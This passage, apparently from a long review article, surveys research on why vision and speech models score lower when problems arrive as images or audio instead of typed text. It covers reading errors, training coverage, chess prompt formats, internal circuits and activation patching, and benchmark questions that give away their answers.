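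Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% with typed text, as one would expect if models were skipping steps. However, the difference was not statistically significant when they compared errors within the same model and benchmark. They describe their evidence for the skipped-steps explanation as not fully causal.

### Reading errors and unchecked mistakes

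Liu and colleagues attribute more of the loss to errors in reading the text. They had separate text-recognition programs transcribe the VISTA-Bench questions and gave the transcripts to two models. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Model | Typed | Image | Transcript by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Transcript by Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1 | 52.3 | 56.0 | 33.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 35.4 |

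Transcripts made with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent program, recovered more than half of each model's loss. The remaining 3.1 and 2.4 points most likely come from mistakes or changes of layout in the transcripts, because the model receives typed text whether it is given the transcript or the original problem. Liu and colleagues argue instead that these points must reflect something other than recognition errors. Any difficulty with reasoning from images would show up in the difference between the transcript and image scores, which is 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.7 for InternVL3.5-8B.

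Even those figures mix two causes, because PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 may read difficult print better than the models do. With transcripts from Tesseract, an older program, the models did far worse than they did with the images. The size of each term therefore depends on what produces the transcript. Having the tested model write its own transcript, as Lau and colleagues did, is the better way to find out whether it can use what it reads.

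Having a capable model transcribe problems before solving them can also lower its score. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% on GSM8K images, but 68.2% when it first transcribed the problems and then solved the transcribed versions. A tester who didn't examine the transcripts might attribute the drop to poor reading, although the model read the images well enough to solve nearly all the problems directly.

Another possible cause is that models don't go back to the image to check their work. *Seeing Is Not Checking* planted a false statement in a model's reasoning and measured how often the model recovered. On MATH problems, five of ten models recovered significantly more often when the problem was given as text than when it was rendered as an image. Text had a much larger advantage on questions about photographs, averaging 35.5 points. If a model corrects its mistakes less often when the problem is an image,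 it could lose several points even when its reasoning is as long as usual. Neither Lau and colleagues' length check nor a prompt to think step by step would rule this out.

### Fonts, resolution and layout

How the text looks in the image can change a score by as much as switching from typed text to an image. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points. White text on black and fixed-width letters did not lower scores on average, but a handwriting-style font did.

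Illegible letters don't seem to fully explain the drop in accuracy. When two of the models transcribed samples in the handwriting font, they got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong, and they weren't significantly more likely to miss problems where they made more transcription errors. But the check used only 50 problems for each model on each benchmark, and a single misread number can make the answer to an arithmetic problem wrong.

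Larger print improves accuracy only up to a certain size. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with text at 32 to 48 points, while at 64 points the extra line breaks made it level off or fall slightly. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's accuracy fell by 7.7 points with 9-point text and 9.2 with Brush Script, but almost not at all with larger or standard fonts. In Sun and colleagues' tests on school science questions, most models kept their accuracy when the image shrank to half its width and height, but declined sharply when it shrank further.

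The loss also depends on the image's layout. When Lau and colleagues forced the MATH-500 images into a square, the average loss for their four smaller models rose from 7.2 to 10.8 points. The transcript control helps explain the increase. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, nearly all of the extra loss came from T − C, which rose from −2.06 to 2.94, so the model's copies were worse. For InternVL3.5-1B, most of the extra loss came from C − I.

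Switching the square images to white text on black raised both these models' scores by more than five points but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by about six. The best style varies by model, so a tester who tries only one may overstate or understate the gap.

Models can score higher on images of real documents than on typed text. Sun and colleagues asked questions about scientific papers, leaving out those that depended on tables or figures. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% correctly from typed text and 77.3% from images of the original pages. The researchers suggest this is because models have seen many such pages in training. InternVL3-8B's results fit this explanation. It scored 44.0% with typed text, 44.6% with a plain image of the same text, and 54.4% with the original pages.

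GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% with the plain rendering, so most of its gain didn't depend on the look of the original pages. Its typed score may have been unusually low for another reason, such as difficulty with a very long prompt. When a model does much better with images of text than with the text itself, a tester should look for problems in the typed version before crediting the images.

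## How does training coverage decide which abilities show?

Training coverage is how much of a model's training pairs a given kind of input with a given kind of task. One hypothesis is that a model shows an ability on the forms of input it was trained to use that ability on, and that the ability carries over only partly to other forms. The suggestion that models do well on pages from real scientific papers because they saw many such pages in training is one case of this hypothesis.

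Let n(f, t) be the amount of training on task t with input in form f. The hypothesis predicts that the model's score on t in form f rises with n(f, t), and rises more slowly with training on t in other forms. A model that had learned algebra only from typed text could not solve photographed problems if none of that learning carried over between forms. With complete carry-over, it would solve them as well as typed ones, provided it could read the photographs.

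### Chess in a game record and in conversation

An early case involved only typed text. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues the text it receives instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) had earlier tried to get GPT-4 to play chess using long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but it lost badly to a chess engine searching to a depth of one. The new model played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It easily beat a version of the chess engine Stockfish that Slatton rated at 1700, lost to one rated at 2000, and never tried an illegal move.

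The prompt was a game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a standard way to store chess games as text. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gives an example, shown here without its line for the result:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

The natural continuation of this record is Black's first move, and the model supplied "e5", the standard reply. In conversation, a user might ask for the same move like this:

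> We're playing chess and you have the black pieces. I've moved my king's pawn forward two squares. What do you play?

Both prompts describe the same position, so a text-only evaluation could find the ability or miss it depending on which one the tester typed.

Carlini played a few dozen games against the model, including positions that had never occurred online, and it made thousands of moves without an illegal one, so memorised games don't explain the result. But its play depended heavily on what the game record looked like. When the record began with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king too. That is a terrible move, but people who play this opening often make it.

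Carlini also gave the model chess puzzles with either the real game history or a legal but very unlikely series of moves that led to the same position. The model did only half as well with the unlikely history, although the best move was the same. It may have predicted weak moves because the players seemed weak, or it may have lost track of the pieces. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, the model did best when the record resembled a normal game.

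OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. A model that learned to continue such games would learn mostly good moves, so they could be the source of this skill. The statement is about GPT-4, however, and we can only infer that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games. GPT-4 did have them in its training data but still failed when Slatton described the board to it, so coverage during pretraining was not enough to make the ability visible.

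Slatton blamed chat training, the later stage that uses human ratings to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The format of the prompt is another possible cause. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of a game so far with a valid reply, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own, so that its answer became a game record. If these changes bring back most of the skill, chat training can't have erased it.

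The prompt is only part of the explanation. Willison noted that no other company's model had shown talent for chess, and attributed this to the games OpenAI selected for training. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, points out that Dynomight found a much smaller difference between chat models and their untuned versions in other model families. This may be because those models never learned to play well, so chat training had little skill to hide. Rauno also cites an analysis by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. A rating based on such games therefore measures both whether a model can keep track of the board in a given format and how well it chooses moves.

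In experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that the effect of the prompt format persisted through fine-tuning. However, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChessLLM on board positions in FEN and report a rating of 1788 in matches against Stockfish. A model can evidently learn to play from a notation other than the game record if its training covers that notation well enough.

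Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of each notation its models' training data contained, but researchers can run a cleaner test on models they train themselves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a known set of chess games totaling 54 billion tokens, by players rated from 800 to 3000, followed by 156,000 puzzles. Training two models on the same games, each in a different notation, would show directly how far the skill carries over between notations.

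### How often a concept appears in captions

Some large collections of captioned images are public, so researchers can count how often different concepts appear in them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, most of them objects, across five collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging program detected it in the image. They then compared the counts with how well 34 models performed. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can label a photo by finding the class name that fits it best. The other 24 generate images from text.

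Performance rose with the logarithm of the count. For CLIP's accuracy on a concept that appears in n pairs, the relation is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose b is ten percentage points. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 then adds ten points. The next ten points take another 9,000 pairs, and the ten after that take 90,000.

Near-copies of the test images in the training data don't seem to fully explain why models do better on common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and analysed a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was substantially lower, but still higher for more common concepts. The same pattern held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

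They then collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 classes, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not fully explain the gap, because telling one small brown snake from another is harder than recognising a goldfish, however many examples a model has seen.

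An experiment that changes how often concepts appear in training avoids this problem. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to show a CLIP-style model rare concepts more often. The model processed half as many samples as the comparison model, but did better on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones. The results also include exceptions to the logarithmic rule, such as some common classes with low accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of concepts, which hides these exceptions, so their formula predicts accuracy poorly for any single concept.

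Coverage depends on how pictures are paired with words, and many pairs teach a model little. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, no concept appeared in both the image and the caption. People also omit from captions what they consider obvious or irrelevant. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a widely used web collection, while only about 0.2% of the data bears on reasoning about time. Colours are also easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, whereas a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam. A model can therefore be trained on millions of photographs taken before some event and still learn little about "before".

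Counts of single concepts also miss how often two of them occur together. For a pair of concepts c₁ and c₂, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses the pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂))],

which is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. The study compares accuracy on the 5% of inputs with the highest values and the 5% with the lowest, and treats the difference as the cost of an unfamiliar combination.

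More exposure doesn't necessarily teach a model how concepts fit together. *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) separately counted verbs, nouns and their combinations in training data for models that search first-person video. Greater exposure was associated with finding the right clip more often, but not with better recognition of which action belonged to which object, which the study tested by swapping the verbs or nouns in captions. A higher score on a well-covered concept may therefore reflect familiarity with the words and scenes more than the ability a tester wants to measure.

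### Training on typed reasoning paired with images

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that add the missing training and measure the result. Sun and colleagues found that models often skip their reasoning when a problem arrives as an image. They had two models solve typed training problems and kept the solutions with correct final answers. They then trained each model to produce its own saved solution when it saw the same problem as an image. The training adjusted only the language model, not the image encoder.

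Training on arithmetic problems from GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of GSM8K problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on typed problems barely changed. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so if the researchers kept one solution for each, a few thousand examples closed a gap of 63 points. Prompting the model to think step by step produced most of that gain without any training, so the training mainly taught the model to reason step by step by default.

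Sun and colleagues also trained on exam questions from MMLU and tested whether the gains carried over. The table shows accuracy on MMLU after training on each set.

| Model and training set | Typed, before | Typed, after | Image, before | Image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | 78.4 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 59.8 | 75.2 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
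| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | 59.8 | 73.6 | 33.9 | 72.5 |

After training on arithmetic alone, InternVL3-8B gained 34 points on MMLU questions shown as images. It also gained 15 points on the typed questions, so nearly half of the improvement was not specific to images. A smaller modality gap is not by itself a sign of success, because it can result from a lower typed score. After Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU, its gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its typed score dropped by 6.2 points.

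Sun and colleagues used MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that involve real pictures, to check that the training did no damage. The training passed this check: when the whole question appeared in the image, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points after training. The results also show no sign that learning to reason about printed text helps with harder visual material in that format.

### Training on problems solved only as text

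To choose training problems, Lau and colleagues gave each model about 45,000 mathematics problems, both as typed text and as images. They kept the problems that the model solved as text but not as images, which came to between 1,586 and 4,043 per model. They call this method TIGER.

Instead of copying its typed solutions, the model learned by trial and error. It wrote eight solutions to each image problem, and each solution received a reward r of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. Training then made a solution more or less likely according to

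A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If two of eight solutions are correct and all have the right format, A is about +1.7 for the correct ones and −0.6 for the others. If all eight fail in the same way, none scores better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore strengthens solutions that the model can already produce from the image at least occasionally.

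Lau and colleagues trained other copies of the models on the same problems in typed form to see whether the images mattered. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on six benchmarks whose problems contain images. The first two benchmarks consist of text rendered as images, and the others include diagrams, charts and other pictures.

| Benchmark | Before training | After typed training | After image training |
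|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, rendered | 70.9 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning), rendered | 77.1 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| MathVista | 75.7 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| MathVerse | 54.5 | 57.5 | 65.8 |
| MathVision | 51.2 | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| EMMA (mathematics, science and code) | 30.6 | 34.8 | 36.3 |

Averaged over these benchmarks and all four models, image training added 5.8 points and typed training added 2.7. Typed training thus gave a little under half the benefit of image training, which is the partial carry-over that the hypothesis predicts. The choice of problems also mattered. On three benchmarks, InternVL3.5-1B gained about half as much from randomly chosen problems as from the same number of selected ones, with both sets shown as images.

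Better reading doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B copied no more of the MATH-500 problems correctly after training than before, but it solved 56 more of those it copied correctly. Its final score of 82.4% is also higher than the 75.5% it scored on typed problems before training, so the training must have improved its mathematics, or at least its answering habits, as well as its use of images. The comparison can't show how much of the original gap remained, because the trained model's typed score probably rose too.

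The models also improved outside mathematics, but by less. Each model gained an average of between 0.9 and 2.3 points across four benchmarks, which covered general visual questions, academic subjects, charts and spatial relations. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose by 4.1 points on academic questions with pictures and by 0.9 points on charts, although none of the training images contained a chart or a photograph.

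### Closing the speech gap

In a similar experiment, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) trained two text models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to accept recorded speech (*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*). Such training can cause forgetting, where the model's predictions from text drift away from those of the original model, or misalignment, where the model predicts different next words for a spoken passage than for the same passage in text. Across many training runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, differences in misalignment accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores on spoken questions.

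The researchers had 141,612 hours of natural recordings, but these covered far fewer topics than web text. When the model learned in the usual way, by predicting the next word in the transcript, more data made its misalignment across a broad range of topics worse. The misalignment decreased when the model instead learned to match the probabilities that the original text model gave for the same passage.

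In a second stage, the researchers added speech on topics that the recordings lacked. They sorted web text into 128 clusters, measured the model's misalignment on each, and used a synthesiser to read out passages from the clusters where it was worst. They weighted each cluster by the fifth power of its misalignment, so a passage from a cluster with twice the misalignment was 32 times as likely to be chosen. The added speech was about 1,400 hours, only 1% of the original data.

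Adding training speech that favoured poorly covered topics reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's average gap on six benchmarks from 8.0 to 4.6 points. The improvement was greatest where coverage had been poor. On spoken school science questions, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 76.7%. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the gap had been only 0.3 points and the extra speech made no difference. Adding the same amount of speech without favouring the weak topics raised the science score to only 71.9%. Coverage therefore has to match the subject as well as the form of the input.

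The gap shrank less for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 7.9 points to 6.2, and that model still scored 13.9 points lower on spoken science questions than on typed ones. For both sizes, the added training narrowed the gap but did not close it, and a pipeline that gave the original model a transcript still scored higher.

### How later training can hide an ability

Training on one form of input can also make an ability less visible in another. Cuervo and colleagues found that GLM-4-Voice, a speech model, scored 13.6 points lower on typed questions than the text model it came from. Their own speech models, which were trained to match the predictions of their original text model, lost nothing on average.

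Lau and colleagues also report a more puzzling result for Vision-SR1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that its developers had trained further to reason about images. It kept the original model's score on MathVista but solved only 34.1% of the rendered MATH-500 problems, compared with 58.3% for the original, and its score on the typed problems fell even more. After TIGER's training, it solved 52.9% of the rendered problems.

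Low scores like these could mean that the model has lost the ability or no longer uses it under ordinary conditions. One way to tell is to check how much prompting or training it takes to restore the ability. If three examples restore a model's chess, or one added line restores its arithmetic, later training had hidden the skill without removing it. If recovery takes thousands of new problems, as with Vision-SR1, the model may have relearned part of the skill. Refusal training, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-4o not to identify speakers, hides an ability deliberately, and a tester can also ask whether that ability is lost or just unused.

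An ability may stay hidden because later training rewarded other responses. Many training questions about pictures have answers of a word or two. A model trained on them may learn to reply briefly to images, even when the image contains an arithmetic problem. Sun and colleagues recommend training models to reason at length about images instead of relying on such short answers. Chat training could hide chess ability in much the same way if it contains many conversations and few complete games. OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm this.

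### What training coverage does not explain

The hypothesis does not easily explain skills that appear without obvious practice, such as Veo 3's ability to draw the outlines of objects and solve some mazes. Videos on the web contain shadows, drawings and people walking through corridors, which might count as practice, but almost any success could be explained this way after the fact. The hypothesis can be tested only if researchers define and measure coverage before they test the model.

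Knowing what the training covered also isn't enough to predict how much will carry over. TIGER's training images contained only printed mathematics, yet training on them raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 11.3 points on MathVerse, which has geometric diagrams, and by 1.4 points on questions about where objects are in a room. It makes sense that geometry benefited more, but no existing theory would have predicted the size of either gain.

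Some failures may have little to do with training coverage. If an encoder blurs the letters in a tiny font until two words look the same, training the language model cannot recover the difference. Better coverage can help a model use the information that reaches it, but reading smaller print may require changing the encoder or the resolution.

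## What happens inside the model when the modality changes?

A model that solves a typed sum but fails on a picture of it might process the two differently, or it might process both the same way but get worse input from the picture. Researchers can't tell which from test scores. With open-weight models, they can investigate by changing the model's internal values and seeing how this affects its answer.

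### Circuits and activation patching

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a small set of these components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a particular task.

Researchers use activation patching to look for circuits, copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers 70 to "56 + 14". A researcher also runs it on "56 + 34", records the output of one attention head, and pastes that value into the first run. If 90 becomes more likely relative to 70, the head carries information about the second number. If nothing changes, either the head doesn't matter for this sum or another component can perform the same function.

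Nikankin and colleagues looked for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, using five tasks that each had a text version and an image version. The models did sums, recalled facts about people and landmarks, counted objects, named the colour of an object in a row, and judged whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of patching each one. They multiplied the change in a component's value between two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes with that value. They then built circuits from the components with the largest estimated effects.

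To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the value of each component outside it with that component's value on a prompt with a different answer. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions in the input.

### Different components with similar functions

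Nikankin and colleagues measured the overlap between a task's text and image circuits as the number of components shared by both circuits divided by the number in either. They adjusted this measure so that two random circuits of the same sizes would score zero. On average, the circuits overlapped by only 18%, and the overlap varied between parts of the prompt. The researchers also replaced each part of one circuit with the matching part of the other.

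| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the image, or the text that replaces it | About 0% | As bad as using random components |
| Query: the typed question | 12% | Little effect |
| Answer: the last position, where the model responds | 38% | Little effect |

The models therefore process an image differently from its text equivalent. They then handle the question and the answer in much the same way for both, though often with different components. This was true even of Gemma-3-12B, whose language model was trained on images from the start.

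The 18% figure can make the circuits look more separate than they are. If a text circuit has seven components and an image circuit has the same seven plus eight others, the overlap is only 7/15, or 47%, even though the image circuit contains the whole text circuit. Other methods find more sharing. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared the neurons that reasoning questions activated in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a related text model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of all the neurons activated in either model, 74.5% were activated in both. This result compares two models, so it doesn't contradict the 18% overlap between two forms of one task. A preliminary note in *Circuits Updates* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) describes internal features that respond to the same concept in prose, in code that draws pictures, and in pictures made of typed characters.

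*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applied the circuit method to speech in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The parts that process the data overlapped between modalities by about 1% in Qwen2-Audio but by more than 40% in Ultravox. The parts for the query and the answer were interchangeable, but swapping the data-processing parts still reduced performance to nearly random levels, so components can overlap substantially without performing the same function.

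Cho and colleagues also gave the models recordings and typed text that contradicted each other. For example, one might state that a map shows closed stations in normal font, and the other that it shows open stations in normal font. On these questions, Qwen2-Audio's answer agreed with the recording only 33% of the time. This rose to 82% when the researchers disabled its text circuit. The model had processed the content of the recording but usually answered from the text.

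### Sending image representations back to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues found that an image's vectors became more similar to those of the matching text in later layers. By then, the model had already copied much of the image's information to the positions of the question and answer. They suspected that the text-like vectors formed too late to be fully useful.

In an experiment called back-patching, researchers ran the model on an image, recorded the image's vectors at a later layer, where they are more text-like, and ran the model again with those vectors pasted into an earlier layer. The remaining layers could then work with the more text-like vectors. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

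The benefit was uneven. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, while the average gain across the other 14 combinations of model and task was about 3.7 points. Pixtral scored 38.4 points lower on recalling facts with images than with text, and back-patching recovered only 2.4 of those points.

The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which probably inflates the gains. Back-patching gives the model extra computation, so they applied it to typed prompts as a control. The gains on typed prompts were smaller in about 79% of cases, which suggests that extra computation was not the main cause. Back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from a standard image benchmark.

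In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in 14 models by asking about things shown in pictures, such as which country a glacier is in. They counted only pictures whose subject the model had identified. Eleven models did worse with the picture than with the name given as text, where the text score came from either the same model or the text model it was built from. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, answered 28% of questions correctly from pictures, while its text model answered 44% correctly from names.

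When a text model is given a name, its early layers retrieve facts about the person or thing named. In three LLaVA models, the subject of a picture became clearly identifiable only in the middle or late layers, after the layers that retrieve these facts. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the subject early and used similar pathways for pictures and names. They also lost little or no accuracy when given pictures instead of names.

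Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that only the text model had answered correctly and pasted its early-layer outputs into the LLaVA models. The LLaVA models answered 35% of these questions correctly when the outputs were placed in the positions chosen to help most, and 16% when the positions were random. With back-patching, they answered 13%. The early-layer outputs seem to matter, but back-patching did no better than random placement, which fits the small gains that Nikankin and colleagues found on factual recall.

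Asking the model to reason step by step often worked better. It raised Pixtral-12B's score with pictures from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its text model scored with the same kind of prompt. When a model writes down a name, the name re-enters the sequence as text, so the early layers can use it. This may also help explain why models often solve their own written copy of a problem better than the original image.

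Image vectors may resemble text earlier than these studies suggest. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared them with text vectors from several layers, not just the same layer. It matched 68% of the image vectors to relevant words, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods. At the input, image vectors were most like text vectors from the middle layers, around 8 to 16. Comparing the two at the same layer would miss this, because the encoder has already processed the image while the words are still unprocessed. The result is compatible with late recognition in LLaVA, since a vector could resemble the word "ice" before the model identifies the glacier in the picture.

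*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) argues that image vectors barely change between layers in PaliGemma-3B, a small open model. Pasting early image vectors into the late layers hardly affected the model's output. However, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the image before the late layers, in which case changing the image vectors there would make little difference anyway.

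### Similar speech and text, different answers

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether a smaller modality gap goes with more similar internal vectors for speech and text. They trained speech versions of four text models. At several stages of training, they gave each model the same questions as speech and as text, averaged the vectors for each form, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

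The modality gap was smaller when the similarity was higher. Similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and for 39% when they trained the whole model. Matching each word to the most similar part of the recording raised the 75% to 81%.

This does not prove that greater similarity narrows the gap, because similarity tends to rise and the gap tends to shrink as training continues. Some of the narrowing also came from lower text scores. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, the text score fell from 75.1 to 71.7 while the gap fell from 40.9 to 28.3 points.

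Xiang and colleagues therefore changed the vectors directly. They found the three parts of each recording that matched their words least well and turned the vectors for those parts to point in the same direction as the vectors for the typed words. Accuracy improved in three of four models. It rose from 45.8% to 49.2% for the version of Llama-3.1-8B with added weights, but fell from 36.5% to 32.9% for the fully trained version. In one case, the change corrected an error in which a model had recognized "Brittany" as "Britain". The new directions came from the typed question, so the researchers had partly given the model the right word.

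Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that speech and text vectors became similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, but that this similarity doesn't guarantee the same answer. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that in models that also generate speech, the middle layers represent speech in a text-like form and the last few convert it back.

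Hsu and colleagues then measured how strongly each layer favoured the correct answer:

margin = probability of the correct answer − probability of the most likely wrong answer.

The researchers used the set of 1,000 reasoning questions that includes the web-of-lies puzzles. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 of them correctly only when they were typed, and for these its average margin in the last six layers was 0.135 higher with text than with speech. It answered 107 correctly only when they were spoken, and for these the margin was 0.230 higher with speech. Some difference was expected because the researchers had sorted the questions by the model's final answers. The result shows that the difference is present in the late layers, but not what causes it.

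Speech and text vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in the small part that decides the answer. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the model answers "yes" when the second is positive and "no" when it is negative. If the text vector is (10, 1) and the speech vector is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98,

but the answers are opposite.

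The two studies also looked at models at different stages of training. Xiang and colleagues included models early in training that had barely learned to use speech, so making speech more like text could remove many of those models' errors. Hsu and colleagues looked at the errors that remained in finished models. Even in finished models, weak similarity did not always mean a large gap. In Qwen2-Audio, the vectors never became very similar, but the gap was 43.1 points on spoken exam questions and only 2.2 on the reasoning questions.

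Hsu and colleagues also made Qwen2.5-Omni's late layers concentrate their attention on fewer parts of the recording. The model then favoured one answer more strongly, whether or not it was correct. This shows that attention affects how decisively the model answers, but it doesn't show that changing attention would close the gap.

### What TIGER changed inside the model

Lau and colleagues looked for internal changes that might explain why TIGER, their training on problems a model had solved only as text, improved reasoning from images. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B typed problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt. From the differences, they extracted a few main directions that they associate with reasoning. They then measured how much of the model's state on an image problem lay along those directions:

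activation = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

Here h is the model's internal state, P keeps only the part of h that lies along the chosen directions, and the double bars denote length. The result is 0 if none of the state lies along those directions and 1 if all of it does.

TIGER raised the average activation from 0.315 to 0.377, while the same training on typed problems raised it to 0.356. Higher activation also correlated with correct answers, at about 0.37 to 0.43. Lau and colleagues caution that their method does not identify the causes of reasoning. Because the directions come from an instruction to reason step by step, they may partly reflect whether the model is about to write out its steps.

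Higher activation can't explain all the benefits of training on images. Lau and colleagues also trained the model to copy its correct typed solutions, or to prefer them to its incorrect answers from images. Each method raised accuracy on the rendered MATH-500 problems by about six points, but activation barely changed (0.317 and 0.321).

A patching experiment gives more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the trained model's image representations into the original model, its accuracy on those problems rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, or 4.3 of the 11.5 points that the full training added. Part of the improvement came from better representations of the image, and the rest probably came from changes in how the model used them.

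### How far the findings extend

These experiments used open-weight models, and most of the patching was on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers usually can't patch the internal values of closed models, so they don't know whether the largest ones work the same way. Finding circuits also required short prompts with one-word answers, and a long chain of reasoning may use other components. For the prompts tested, a patching experiment shows the effect of the components the researchers changed, but it can't rule out other causes.

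Even so, the results give testers a reason to check each modality separately. The LLaVA models could identify the subjects of pictures, and the text models they were built from could recall facts about those subjects when given their names, but the LLaVA models often failed to recall those facts from the pictures. A model could score well on both a recognition test and a typed knowledge test and still fail in this way. To find the failure, a tester has to show the model the picture and ask for the fact.

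## Do multimodal benchmarks test the modality they name?

A text-only evaluation misses some abilities because the model never receives an image or a sound. The opposite error occurs when a test includes images or sound but a model can pass without them. The model's score then looks like evidence of sight or hearing, although part of it comes from reading and general knowledge. In CaTS-Bench, for example, most models did not need the plots when they also had the numbers.

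### How a question gives its answer away

Suppose a benchmark shows a photograph of a beekeeper at work and asks:

> Why is the beekeeper puffing smoke into the hive?
>
> - A. To calm the bees
> - B. To paint the wood
> - C. To sweeten the honey
> - D. To attract butterflies

The question describes everything that matters in the photograph, so a model that knows why beekeepers use smoke can answer without seeing the photograph. A model that doesn't know can still rule out B, C and D because they make little sense.

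Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call this kind of shortcut knowledge-based and distinguish it from a statistical one. If the designer instead asked what the beekeeper is holding, and offered a smoker, a brush, a hive tool and a frame of honeycomb, general knowledge would no longer be enough to answer the question. But if "smoker" were the right answer to most such questions, a model trained on similar ones could do well by always choosing it.

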